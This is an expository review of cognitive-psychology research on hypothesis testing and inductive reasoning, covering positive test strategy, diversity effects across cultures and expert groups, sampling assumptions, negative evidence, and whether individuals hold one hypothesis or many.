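If people prefer positive tests because these are usually more informative, they should prefer them less when hypotheses cover a large share of the possible cases. Hendrickson, Perfors and Navarro (2014) examined this with a version of the game Battleships in *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing*. The 501 players had to find five rectangular ships on a grid of 400 squares. They could ask to see a random square with a ship on it (a hit), ask to see a random empty square (a miss), or choose a square to check. The ships covered between 10% and 90% of the grid, depending on the group.

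Players asked for fewer hits and more misses as the ships got bigger. When they picked their own squares, they leaned towards those about equally likely to be occupied or empty, which are the most informative. They still had some preference for positive evidence. When ships covered half the grid, hits and misses should have been about equally useful, but around 71% of the requests for one or the other were for hits. In a version reported in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* (Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors, 2016), players could ask only for hits or misses, and those with large ships asked for misses more often.

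A grid shows at a glance how much space the ships take up, which might make the adjustment unusually easy. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014), in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, therefore used drawings of imaginary plankton that differed in colour, ring size and number of arms. They told 180 people that 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich in a valuable substance. People could ask for a labelled example of either rich or poor plankton. Most commonly, they asked for equal numbers of each. Those who had a preference tended to ask for the rarer kind, even when that was the poor kind. Over the whole experiment, 52% of requests were for rich plankton, a small but reliable bias. The adjustment to rarity was reliable only in high-scoring rounds.

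So the preference for positive tests is partly a sensible response to how rare things are and partly a habit that persists without a reason. But these experiments gave people advantages that Wason's did not. The players knew the size of the target set, and most of the evidence concerns requests for known examples, which Wason's students could not make.

### What still counts as an error

Whatever the merits of positive tests, most of Wason's students were highly confident of a rule that was wrong. McKenzie, following Klayman, attributes their mistake to how they judged the answers. Someone who has tried only numbers that go up in twos ought to notice that the rule might be broader. The set 8, 10, 12 is certain to get a "yes" whether the rule is "increasing by two" or just "increasing". By Bayes's theorem, that answer does not change the odds between the two rules, and neither does a fourth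 or fifth "yes" of the same kind. The size principle does not help here, because the students chose these sets themselves and did not receive them as random examples of the rule.

A preference for positive tests can be harmless if people interpret the answers correctly. Imaginary creatures called Gloms and Fizos live on a planet in equal numbers. Ninety per cent of Gloms gurgle a lot, and so do 50% of Fizos. Only 10% of Gloms wear hula hoops, compared with 50% of Fizos. For a visitor who wants to know whether a creature is a Glom, the two features are equally informative to ask about. After "yes, I gurgle" or "no, I don't wear hula hoops", the chance that it is a Glom is 64%, and after the opposite answers it is 17%. People who are testing whether it is a Glom prefer to ask about gurgling, because a Glom would probably say yes. This does not mislead them as long as they draw the right conclusion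 from each answer, and let a "yes" raise their confidence only modestly, from 50% to 64%.

Wason's instructions make it hard to say whether announcing a rule after three or four sets was a mistake. He had asked for as few sets as possible, and announcing a rule was itself a good test, since he told students at once if they were wrong. Of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule at their next attempt, so it would be harsh to call their approach inefficient. But he had also told them to wait until they were highly confident, and they seemed very surprised to be wrong, so they probably hadn't meant their announcements as tests. He added that in real life nobody is there to say whether a conclusion is right.

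The students who went on to announce further wrong rules are harder to defend. They knew by then that several rules could fit 2, 4, 6. Yet just over half the time, the first set a student tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rejected rule.

People can also apply the positive test strategy to a question it does not suit. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people chose interview questions to find out whether someone was an extrovert. They often chose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts can answer that as well as extroverts can, so the answer reveals little. Asking about extroverted behaviour was reasonable, but this question assumed that the person behaved that way. When more informative questions are available, people usually choose them, though they still prefer those to which an extrovert would say yes.

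Evidence from negative tests is sometimes hard to get. A university can see whether the students it admits do well, but it seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. If its admission criteria exclude many good students, the university will not find this out from its own records. Admitting a few applicants who fail the criteria would provide the missing evidence, but the university would then be admitting some students it expects to do badly.

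In another of Wason's tasks, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number behind it. Most choose E alone or E and 4. Nothing behind the 4 can break the rule, because consonants are allowed to have even numbers behind them too. The 7 does need checking, since a vowel behind it would break the rule. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. They check the beer drinkers and the people under 19, because the setting makes it obvious which combination would break the rule.

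## Whether more numerous and more varied examples always strengthen a conclusion

In Wason's number task, a student who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" learns no more from a fifth set of numbers that fits it than from the second. A similar question arises with categories. If someone already knows that lions have a property, how much does learning that tigers have it too strengthen a conclusion about other animals, and would learning the same about cows strengthen it more?

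The accounts differ more sharply on this question than on most. In the similarity-coverage model, adding another mammal as an example can never weaken an argument about all mammals, and it usually helps more if it is unlike the others. On the Bayesian view, an extra example can weaken a conclusion if someone picked it from among the things that have the property. Relevance theory implies that people consider why someone would mention these examples together.

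### Why variety should usually count

Philosophers of science such as Carl Hempel have long recommended varied evidence. Bayes's theorem shows when they are right. Suppose the conclusion is that all mammals have some property, and the premises say that two particular mammals have it. If the conclusion is true, both premises must be true. With weak sampling, where the choice of animals has nothing to do with whether they have the property, this gives

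P(all mammals | both animals) = P(all mammals) ÷ P(both animals)

The top of the fraction is the same whichever two animals the premises mention, so the conclusion is more probable when the two animals were less likely to share a property. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely properties, lions and tigers share 45, lions and cows share 30, and all mammals share 15. The conclusion then has a probability of 15/45, or 33%, given lions and tigers, and 15/30, or 50%, given lions and cows.

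Varied examples usually strengthen a conclusion because dissimilar living things share fewer properties, but there are exceptions. Suppose that of 100 chemicals a living thing might contain, 4 occur in all living things, 20 in both sparrows and dogs, and 40 in both sparrows and seeds, because sparrows absorb chemicals from the seeds they eat. Finding a chemical in sparrows and dogs then gives a 20% chance that all living things contain it. Finding it in sparrows and seeds gives only a 10% chance, even though sparrows are much less similar to seeds than to dogs.

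The value of variety also depends on how someone chose the examples. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, illustrate this with a learner who considers six groups of mammals that might share a property and thinks them equally likely. The groups are the dog family (36 species), bears (8), kangaroos and their relatives (59), all marsupials (334), all placental mammals (4,000) and all mammals (5,000). If dogs and koalas have the property, only the group of all mammals fits, however the examples were chosen. If dogs and wolves have it, the dog family and the placental mammals also fit.

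With weak sampling, these three groups remain equally likely, so "all mammals" has a probability of 1 in 3. With strong sampling, where someone draws the examples from the animals that have the property, the size principle makes the dog family so much more likely that the probability of "all mammals" drops to about 1 in 20,000. Varied examples support a broad conclusion better in both cases, but the difference is far greater with strong sampling, mainly because similar examples then count against that conclusion.

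### Children who ignore variety

The five-year-olds tested by López's team showed no preference for varied animals. Some developmental psychologists conclude that children learn to use variety as evidence between about 5 and 8, perhaps because younger children cannot yet keep track of how well a set of animals covers a category. Others think that younger children already have this skill but don't show it when asked about animals. The experiment with Jane's and Danielle's dolls supports this second view, but it changed several things at once.

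*Children Prefer Diverse Samples For Inductive Reasoning In The Social Domain* (2016) tested 65 children aged 5 to 7 on animals and people, and on toy preferences and biological properties. The children preferred varied samples in the social domain. The study attributes their failures with animals to their beliefs about the category and the property, not to a general weakness in inductive reasoning.

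A child who thinks that all animals are the same inside could sensibly ignore variety, because a property shared by tigers and lions would be as good evidence about all animals as one shared by tigers and mice. Most adults similarly needed only one piece of floridium to generalize about the rest. In the formula, any pair of animals would then be exactly as likely to share a property as all animals are, so the conclusion would be certain after any pair. Marjorie Rhodes and Daniel Brickman found in 2010 that 7-year-olds did prefer varied samples after thinking about the many ways members of a category differ, such as birds' colour, size and ability to fly.

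Children may also make different assumptions than adults do about the person who shows them the examples. Hayes and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes, Susan Gelman and Brickman in which variety influenced 5-year-olds when an expert on the animals presented the examples, but not when a novice did. It influenced adults in both cases. The children's distinction is reasonable, because a novice may choose two similar animals only because they know no others. The result also shows that 5-year-olds can consider variety even in questions about animals.

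### The Itzaj Maya

Students in the United States, Belgium, Australia, China and Korea have all shown a diversity effect. The best-known exception among adults is the Itzaj Maya, who live by farming and hunting in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala and know its animals very well. López, Scott Atran and colleagues published the comparison in 1997, and *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes it.

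Itzaj adults and University of Michigan students first sorted cards naming their local mammals into groups, then merged and split the groups to form a tree. The researchers used each population's tree to measure similarity, so how varied a pair was depended on how the people being tested grouped the animals. Each person then answered four questions about diversity. For example, Michigan students heard that wolves and deer had one disease and that wolves and coyotes had another, and decided which disease all the other mammals on an island would have. They chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time. The Itzaj, who answered similar questions about their own mammals, chose it 35% of the time, reliably less often than chance.

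They were willing to reason about imaginary diseases, because they answered questions about similarity and typicality just as the students did. They also understood the value of a varied sample. Asked how they would check several bags of corn by looking at only two cobs, they preferred taking one cob from each of two bags to taking two from the same bag.

Their explanations suggest that they were thinking about how animals catch diseases. One woman chose a disease of rats and mice over a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She said that rats and mice are close companions and could pass the disease on by themselves, whereas tapirs and squirrels had probably needed something like a biting bat to infect them. This is a good reason to discount the varied pair, because a bat that bit both animals would explain why they share a disease without making it much more likely that other mammals have it.

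In other cases, the animals that were more alike lived in more varied habitats, so the Itzaj may have been judging variety by habitat. Many Itzaj had also sorted the animals partly by habitat, for instance by grouping monkeys with other mammals that live in trees. When the researchers asked about palms, the Itzaj again gave ecological reasons. They said, for example, that a tall palm can affect a short one more easily than the reverse.

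Coley and colleagues also suggest that people who know a great deal about each species may be less inclined to think of "mammal" as a group, and without that group there is nothing for varied examples to cover. A 1997 comparison of Korean and American students by Incheol Choi and colleagues, described in *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, gives this some support. Drawing attention to the category changed Koreans' inferences about living things and Americans' inferences about social groups, which were the categories that each group was thought less likely to bring to mind unprompted.

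### Tree experts in Chicago

The Itzaj differ from Michigan students in so many ways that comparing them cannot by itself show which difference matters. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, therefore studied three types of American tree expert with at least ten years of experience: taxonomists, landscapers and workers who maintain the trees in public parks. Coley and colleagues had reported early results from this work. One question described two new diseases, one affecting eastern white pines and weeping willows and the other affecting white birches and river birches. The experts judged which disease would affect more other kinds of trees.

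| Group | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|
| Michigan students (mammals) | 96% |
| Taxonomists (trees) | 86% |
| Landscapers (trees) | 71% |
| Itzaj Maya (mammals) | 35% |
| Park maintenance workers (trees) | 27% |

The maintenance workers answered much like the Itzaj, so the explanation cannot be something peculiar to Maya culture. Expertise alone does not prevent people from using variety either, since the taxonomists knew just as much about trees. What each group knew about trees, and what they used that knowledge for, may have mattered more. Nearly all the maintenance workers chose the disease of the two birches, often reasoning that birches catch diseases easily and grow in so many places that a disease would have many chances to spread. Many taxonomists mentioned variety, but some also talked about range or susceptibility, as many landscapers did. The taxonomists and landscapers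 generally had more formal education than the maintenance workers, so schooling could account for part of the difference.

A later study of birds compared the Itzaj, American bird experts and students at Northwestern University, using species from both Illinois and Guatemala. According to *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, only the students reliably preferred varied examples. The other answers should not be called errors, since the researchers themselves say the questions have no obviously correct answer, and a disease that starts in a common and vulnerable tree might reach more species. The results count against the idea that people normally judge such arguments by coverage. They may fall back on coverage when they know little else about the animals or trees.

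### Penguins and polar bears

Medin and his colleagues predicted from relevance theory that more varied examples would sometimes fail to strengthen a conclusion, even for students who know little biology. Penguins and polar bears are a more varied pair than penguins and eagles, which are both birds. But penguins and polar bears both live in the cold, so a property they share may be connected with cold, in which case it will not extend to camels or giraffes.

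To test this, Medin and his colleagues compared pairs of this kind with pairs that were closer biologically but shared no such distinctive feature. On the scale from 1 to 9, arguments from the closer pairs averaged 4.70 and those from the more distant pairs 4.37, but the results for individual arguments varied widely. Skunks and deer supported a conclusion about all animals better than skunks and stink bugs did (5.82 versus 3.68), whereas chimpanzees and dolphins supported a conclusion about all mammals better than chimpanzees and cows did (6.38 versus 4.71).

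These results count against the diversity effect only if people see penguins and polar bears as less alike than penguins and eagles. Medin and his colleagues had checked this by asking 20 research assistants in Belgium which pair was more alike, telling them to judge general similarity and ignore associations. Fifteen chose penguins and eagles.

Evan Heit and Aidan Feeney repeated the check in Britain in 2005 and got the opposite result. They had 45 people rate how similar each pair was from 1 to 9, while 72 others judged how likely it was that all animals had a property that the pair shared. The table shows the averages for three of the comparisons and for all seven.

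| Pair | Similarity | Likelihood for all animals |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin, eagle | 3.18 | 43.6% |
| Penguin, polar bear | 4.18 | 40.1% |
| Camel, rhino | 2.98 | 52.9% |
| Camel, desert rat | 4.18 | 39.5% |
| Chimpanzee, cow | 1.89 | 51.2% |
| Chimpanzee, dolphin | 2.27 | 55.9% |
| Average of the biologically closer pairs | 2.24 | 51.8% |
| Average of the more distant pairs | 3.63 | 44.7% |

The likelihood judgements agreed with those of Medin and his colleagues, with biologically closer pairs again making stronger arguments. But people had rated those pairs as less similar, so the apparent failure of the diversity effect was actually a strong example of it. Across all 13 pairs, the correlation between similarity and likelihood was −0.86, meaning that arguments tended to be stronger when the two animals seemed less alike.

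Heit and Feeney asked 68 more people simply to choose the more similar pair, in case the rating scale had caused the disagreement. These participants chose the biologically distant pair 71% of the time, and 65% of the time when told to ignore associations. That is stronger evidence than the choices of 20 research assistants, although people in the two countries may have understood "similar" differently.

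The result preserves the diversity effect but somewhat weakens similarity as an explanation. Penguins and polar bears presumably seem alike because both live in the cold, and relevance theory uses the same fact to explain why the argument is weak. If similarity ratings already reflect whatever distinctive feature the animals share, a model based on those ratings will predict the right answer without explaining why living in the cold mattered so much. Goodman made the same objection to similarity in general.

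Relevance theory does better when a causal link connects the premises. Nineteen of the 20 research assistants judged a sparrow to be more like a dog than like a seed. Yet Australian students rated sparrows and dogs a much better basis for a conclusion about all living things than sparrows and seeds, with average ratings of 5.88 and 3.65. Across nine such comparisons, the less varied pairs averaged 4.10 and the causally linked pairs 3.89, a small but statistically reliable difference. One comparison went clearly the other way, with rabbits and lettuce averaging 6.00 and rabbits and zebras 5.06.

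### Another bear

Medin and his colleagues also predicted that adding examples could weaken an argument. American students rated an argument from brown bears to buffalo at 5.57, but at only 4.83 when the premises also mentioned polar bears and grizzly bears. The overall average rating fell from 5.17 with fewer premises to 4.63 with more. In their explanations, 57% of participants mentioned the premises' shared feature when there were more premises, compared with 9% when there were fewer. Again there were exceptions. For example, adding cellists and double-bass players to violinists strengthened a conclusion about drummers.

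The similarity models have trouble explaining the result with the bears, just as they do with the crocodiles and kingsnakes. Relevance theory and the Bayesian view both explain the drop by what people assume about the person who made the argument. Someone who knew that buffalo or other mammals had the property would probably have mentioned one of them instead of another bear.

If that is the reason, extra bears should stop weakening the argument when people think nobody chose them. Medin and his colleagues found that students judged an argument from poison ivy to dandelions weaker when it also mentioned poison oak and poison sumac. They suggested telling participants that the premises came from an alphabetical list, in which the three plants might appear together only because of their names.

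Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Leaping to conclusions*, ran a test of this kind with 538 adults recruited online. Participants learned a fact about one animal, for example that grizzly bears produce a certain hormone, and used a slider to rate their confidence that lions produce it too. They then learned that black bears also produce the hormone and gave a new rating. One group believed that earlier players of the game had chosen the extra fact as a helpful example. Another group drew a card from a face-down deck, and the card showed the same fact about black bears.

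The experimenters also varied the other questions in the session to suit the story. The group with the cards saw some odd facts, such as that tortoises do not have more than one fovea in each eye. Two other groups each saw one of the two sets of questions without a story. The table shows how much the extra example changed people's confidence, in percentage points.

| Story and surrounding questions | Tigers → ferrets, adding lions | Grizzly bears → lions, adding black bears | Orangutans → gorillas, adding chimpanzees |
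|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful player, relevant facts | −7.3 | −7.9 | +9.0 |
| No story, relevant facts | −5.4 | −5.4 | +9.6 |
| No story, random-looking facts | −2.6 | −1.2 | +9.3 |
| Card from a deck, random-looking facts | +3.1 | +3.8 | +11.1 |

Adding chimpanzees strengthened the argument about gorillas in every group, as it should if the property belongs to apes. For the other two arguments, the same extra fact lowered confidence when it came from a helpful player and raised it when it came from a card. The rise is well supported for the bears but uncertain for tigers and lions, where the evidence slightly favoured no change. By the end, 37% of the group with the helpful player thought that lions produce the hormone, compared with 78% of the group with the cards. About five points of that gap existed before the black bears were added.

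The two groups without a story fell in between. In Ransom and colleagues' model of these results, people think there is some chance that the example was drawn from the animals with the property, and otherwise treat it as random. The chances that best fit the four groups, in the order of the table, were 31%, 22%, 11% and 0%. So even people who had heard about a helpful player did not behave as if strong sampling were certain.

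The surrounding questions seem important for making a story believable. A 2006 experiment by Philip Fernbach changed only the story, and the extra premises raised confidence in every case, although by different amounts. Ransom and colleagues found it hard to convince people that facts were random, which suggests that participants in ordinary experiments assume someone has chosen the premises sensibly.

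### Variety from a helpful source and from a random page

Hayes and colleagues applied the same idea to variety. Their 184 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely all members of a category were to have a property that three members shared. For mammals, the varied examples were dogs, rats and whales, and the similar ones were rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The experimenters matched the varied and similar sets for typicality, which the original comparison of hippos, rhinos and hamsters had not done.

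Half the participants read that the examples were "deliberately chosen to best illustrate the variety of living things" with the property. The others read that a student had opened a book on plants and animals at random pages and noted the first three living things he or she found, whether or not they had the property. This group's other questions included strange combinations, such as chickens, condors and coconuts as evidence about mammals.

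Varied examples made stronger arguments overall, with an average rating of 5.08 against 4.48 for similar ones. The difference was considerably smaller, though still present, in the group that believed the pages were random. That group also gave higher ratings in general, 5.23 against 4.33. The Bayesian model predicts all three results. If nobody chose rabbits, raccoons and squirrels to illustrate the property's range, their similarity no longer suggests that the range is narrow.

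The first group's instructions nearly stated that variety was informative, so the experiment does not show how much attention people would have paid to it otherwise. Compared with chickens, condors and coconuts, any three mammals may have looked like good evidence about mammals, which could explain some of the higher ratings in the other group. About 30% of the people who read that the examples were deliberately chosen still showed little or no diversity effect.

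Hayes and colleagues infer that most adults assume strong sampling by default, because earlier experiments found clear diversity effects even though participants weren't told how the examples were chosen. But Han and colleagues found no reliable diversity effect across their much larger set of arguments, so the default may not be that strong, or may depend on the animals involved.

### Mozart, Nirvana and a falling rock

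Learning that something lacks a property usually makes people less willing to extend the property to other things. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, found cases in which it makes them more willing. They told 175 students at the University of Leuven, for example, that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain. Across this and similar topics, the students gave a 35% chance that the property extended to something less closely related, such as the music of the rock band Nirvana. The estimate rose to 54% among those who also learned that something quite different, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property.

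The students also wrote down a hypothesis to explain the facts. After hearing about something like the falling rock, more of them proposed that the whole category, such as all music, had the property. Those who proposed this gave the more distant member an average of 73%, while those who thought of a narrower group, or of Mozart alone, gave it about 25%. The increase therefore seems to come from a change in the hypotheses people consider. A second experiment tested 79 students using only animals and found a similar but smaller effect. Learning that dogs have a property and magpies lack it made people more confident that donkeys have it.

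A calculation shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose there are 100 sounds: 10 pieces of classical music, 30 pieces of other music and 60 noises. After hearing about Mozart, a listener thinks the hypotheses "classical music" and "all music" are equally likely. The falling rock lacks the property under both, so if someone picked it at random from all 100 sounds, each hypothesis stays at 50%. If someone instead picked it at random from only the sounds without the property, it was one of 60 under "all music" and one of 90 under "classical music". The rock was therefore more likely to be picked under "all music", so the probability of that hypothesis rises to 60%.

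Suppose instead that the speaker wants to help and favours examples that would lead the listener to the right answer. A speaker who meant "classical music" would often have named a band such as Metallica, because that would have ruled out "all music". Naming a rock instead suggests that no kind of music would have served. In Voorspoels and colleagues' version of this reasoning, the chance of picking an example is proportional to how strongly it would make the listener believe the right hypothesis. With the same invented numbers, the probability of "all music" rises to 69%.

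Their third experiment tested whether people reason like this. They recruited 200 American adults online and presented the negative fact in two ways. Some participants were told that people in an earlier experiment had judged it helpful. Others chose one of 49 face-down cards, each supposedly carrying a random fact, and saw the same negative fact whichever card they chose. As in the work of Ransom and colleagues, the surrounding questions also differed to match how the fact was presented. When participants were told the fact had been judged helpful, it clearly increased generalisation to the more distant member, by 0.41 standard deviations. When it came from a card, the increase was only 0.07, and the data favoured no effect.

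No model that uses only similarities among the categories can predict this. Mozart, Nirvana and a waterfall (which replaced the falling rock in this experiment) are as similar to each other when the fact comes from a person as when it comes from a card, so such a model must predict the same strength in both cases. The similarity-coverage model could explain the increase itself if hearing about the waterfall led people to think of music, rather than all sounds, as the category to cover. But it doesn't explain why they would do so, let alone why they would do so only when somebody meant to help. One could add that the speaker's intention determines which category comes to mind, but then that assumption would explain the result, rather than the model.

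Relevance theory does better, since Medin and his colleagues had expected random selection to weaken such effects. Ransom and colleagues note that differences in mental effort cannot explain their results, because the key facts were the same in every group. They suggest that the results depend instead on how much a fact changes people's beliefs, which also affects relevance in the theory, and they propose measuring this change by how far probabilities shift. This would make relevance theory somewhat more precise and give the Bayesian model an account of which hypotheses people think of first.

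### When the source makes no difference

Beliefs about sampling do not affect every judgement of this kind. In Bosch's experiments in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, people learned about a target group and a contrasting set of items. When only some members of the target group had a new property, a more varied contrasting set made people less willing to generalize the property. The effect was the same whether the experiment suggested strong or weak sampling. When every member of the target group had the property, the variety of the contrasting set had no effect.

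The effect of seeing more examples also depends on whether people are learning about one category or two. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, compared the two situations using the same materials. When people saw examples from only one category, more examples made them less willing to include new items outside the range they had seen, as the size principle predicts.

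When people chose between two categories after seeing examples of both, more examples of one category made them assign more borderline items to it. A similarity model predicts this because it adds up a new item's similarity to every stored example of each category, so each extra example raises the total. This model and the Bayesian model that Hendrickson and colleagues tested each predict one result and get the other wrong, even when adapted to the other task. Telling people how the examples were sampled also changed the effect of having more of them, which the similarity model cannot represent. But the Bayesian model does not explain why people accept more items into a category simply because there is a second one to compare it with.

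## Whether people hold one hypothesis or many

The hypothesis-testing and Bayesian views differ on whether a person holds one rule at a time or gives some probability to every rule that still fits. Much of the evidence for the Bayesian view consists of averages over many people, which cannot settle this question.

Suppose the evidence so far gives one rule a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and a new case fits only the first rule. If everyone in a group weighs both rules, each person puts the chance that the case belongs at 70%. The group's average is also 70% if 70% of its members hold only the first rule and are sure the case belongs, while the other 30% hold only the second and are sure it doesn't.

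Researchers can tell the two groups apart by collecting several answers from each person. Suppose people say yes or no to five cases on which the rules disagree. Those who weigh both rules decide each case separately and give the first rule's answer 70% of the time. The table shows what share of each group would give each series of answers.

| Series of five answers | Everyone weighs both rules | Each person holds one rule |
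|---|---|---|
| All follow the first rule | 17% | 70% |
| Some follow each rule | 83% | 0% |
| All follow the second rule | 0.2% | 30% |

Researchers can also check whether each guess depends on the person's previous one, and whether the order of the evidence matters. Order should not matter to an ideal Bayesian, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same result.

### One rule per person

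*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an analysis of individual answers from more than 100 people who had learned to sort a small set of items, like the nine rocket ships, and then sorted seven new ones. Noah Goodman's model, which averages over many logical formulas, predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each item in category A. But it was poor at predicting each person's series of seven answers, even with an allowance for random slips. Most series looked as if the person had applied one rule or a few throughout, and more people seemed to use the more probable rules.

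Everyday estimates show a similar pattern. In a 2006 study, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best estimate from real baking times. But individual guesses were spread out much like the probabilities of the possible times, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. This is weaker evidence than the series of seven answers, because people may have known different cakes.

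Vul and colleagues also mention studies in which the same person guessed an obscure quantity more than once, and the errors in the guesses were independent. Someone with only one estimate in mind would presumably have repeated it and made the same error each time, so people can know more than they express in a single answer.

### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

*Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) shows how people who each hold one hypothesis can, as a group, match the probabilities given by Bayes's theorem. In its model, a learner keeps a hypothesis while it agrees with the evidence. When the hypothesis fails, the learner draws another at random, with each hypothesis's chance of being drawn equal to its probability given all the evidence so far. In an earlier model by Frank Restle, learners picked a replacement without remembering past evidence, but experiments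 had counted against that assumption.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 hold a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5, 30 hold a second with a probability of 0.3, and 20 hold a third with a probability of 0.2. Then the third turns out to be false. The other two now have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, so on average 12.5 of the 20 people who must choose again will pick the first and 7.5 the second. The average totals become 62.5 and 37.5, which match the probabilities given by Bayes's theorem, although the other 80 people have not reconsidered.

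Bonawitz and colleagues tested the alternative that everyone draws a hypothesis again after each piece of evidence. This gives the same totals, but people should change their minds more often.

In the first experiment, 36 preschoolers and 60 undergraduates predicted which blocks would light up when two red blocks, two yellow blocks, or one of each bumped together. They then saw a red block meet a yellow one, which ruled out 12 of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and predicted again what two blocks of the same colour would do. Among those whose first answers matched what they saw, 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults changed their answers. If they had drawn a new hypothesis before answering again, about 42% of the children and 62% of the adults would be expected to change.

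This result does not prove that they held only one hypothesis. Ruling out some hypotheses leaves the rest in the same order of probability. A person who weighed all 16 and always named the one they personally thought most probable would therefore also have kept naming it until it was ruled out. The predicted rates of change assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities and picks hypotheses at random according to them.

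The second experiment used less conclusive evidence. Red blocks turned on a toy helicopter five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants then guessed the colour of a block that had lost its cover, once at the start and again after each of four trials. In this version of the model, the chance of keeping a guess equals the probability of what just happened if the guess is right. Someone who has guessed red and sees the toy stay off keeps that guess with a probability of 1/6, and otherwise draws a new guess, which may also be red.

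The table shows how well each model predicted people's successive guesses. The numbers are log-likelihoods, and those closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Participants | Keep until it fails | Draw afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | −221 | −262 |
| Children, same experimenter throughout | −229 | −205 |
| Children, new experimenter for each trial | −185 | −223 |

The children in the second row changed their guesses more often than the model predicted. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the children took a repeated question from the same adult as a hint that their answer was wrong. To check this, they ran the third experiment with 40 other children and a new adult for each trial, and the model fitted better.

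People also judge by more than the last few trials. In another test, 20 adults saw the helicopter turn on eight times, stay off twice and then turn on twice more. From the fourth trial onwards, more than 90% said the block was red, even after the two failures. A version of the model that used only the last two trials wrongly predicted a sudden shift to other colours.

To draw a new hypothesis with the right probability, a learner seems to need the probabilities of all the hypotheses, but the model was supposed to make calculating them unnecessary. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the learner still has to draw from these probabilities. They point out that this happens only when a hypothesis fails, and suggest that a step-by-step search could do it without listing every possibility.

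### When one guess is good enough

Some psychologists doubt that a person who considers so few hypotheses is reasoning in a Bayesian way. Michael Mozer and colleagues argued in 2008 that a model needing 20 samples per person (hypotheses or values drawn according to their probability) would still be much the same theory as the Bayesian one, but that a model needing only two is a different theory. Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples.

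Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples can be the best choice when each takes time. Suppose one of two answers is correct with a probability of 0.7. A person who weighs everything always chooses it and is right 70% of the time. A person who draws one sample chooses it 70% of the time, and is right with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Going by the majority of three samples raises the probability of a correct decision only to about 0.61. If acting on a decision takes 10 seconds and each sample takes 5, one sample per decision produces 2.3 correct decisions a minute and three samples produce 1.5. If each sample takes only a tenth of a second, three samples are slightly better, producing 3.6 correct decisions a minute compared with 3.4 for one sample.

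The argument thus depends on how long it takes to think of a hypothesis and on having many decisions to make. It would not justify a doctor considering only one diagnosis for a patient with a dangerous illness. It is consistent with Mozer's description of what people do, because it shows that drawing two samples can be sensible, and a person who has drawn two still doesn't have the full set of probabilities in mind.

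### Editing a rule piece by piece

People may instead keep altering the hypothesis they have and rarely draw a completely new one. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, apply this idea to learning which parts of a system affect which others. Three parts allow 25 possible causal diagrams, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. In their model, a learner keeps one diagram and adds, removes or reverses a few arrows as evidence comes in. The title refers to Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time.

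In an earlier experiment, participants tested such systems and reported their current diagram after each test. As a group, they seemed to choose diagrams in proportion to how probable each one was. Individually, they kept the same or a similar diagram for too long, and when they changed it, they fitted it to the latest test and neglected earlier ones. Across three experiments, the editing model fit individual participants best overall, but their strategies varied considerably and a simpler shortcut fit almost as well.

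A learner who edits one rule at a time can approximate the rules' probabilities without adding them all up. In one standard method, the learner makes a random change to the current rule and adopts the new rule if it is more probable. If it is less probable, the learner adopts it with a probability equal to the new rule's probability divided by the current rule's. If two rules have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the learner always moves from the second to the first, and moves from the first to the second three times in seven. Over many comparisons, the learner spends 70% of the time on the first rule, while only ever comparing two rules at once. After only a few comparisons among many rules, the learner probably still holds a rule close to the starting one.

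Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley (2022), in *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference*, looked for signs of such a short search. Participants ran small experiments to discover a hidden rule, made predictions and wrote down a guess. They then gathered more evidence, or saw evidence someone else had gathered, and revised their guess. The revised guesses reflected the new evidence but also kept peculiar details of the first ones. A model that makes very small edits predicted the revisions better than versions that make larger edits, an ideal Bayesian model, and the model that keeps a hypothesis until it fails and then draws another.

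*Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary learner. A "magic egg" changes the length of a stick it touches. The learner thinks the new length is the old length times the number of stripes on the egg, plus its number of spots, but the spots should be subtracted. The small-edit model can replace the plus with a minus and leave the rest of the rule alone. An alternative model deletes part of the rule and everything that depends on it, then fills the gap at random. To change the plus, it would have to generate the multiplication again. Real participants often changed one part of a rule and kept what depended on it, as the small-edit model predicts.

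The learner still needs a first rule to edit. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues propose that people build it from an example. Someone who sees a scene containing a small blue triangle might start with "something is blue" and extend it to "something is blue and small". The alternative they tested puts rules together at random and checks them afterwards. This is wasteful because about a third of the rules it produces are true of every scene or of none.

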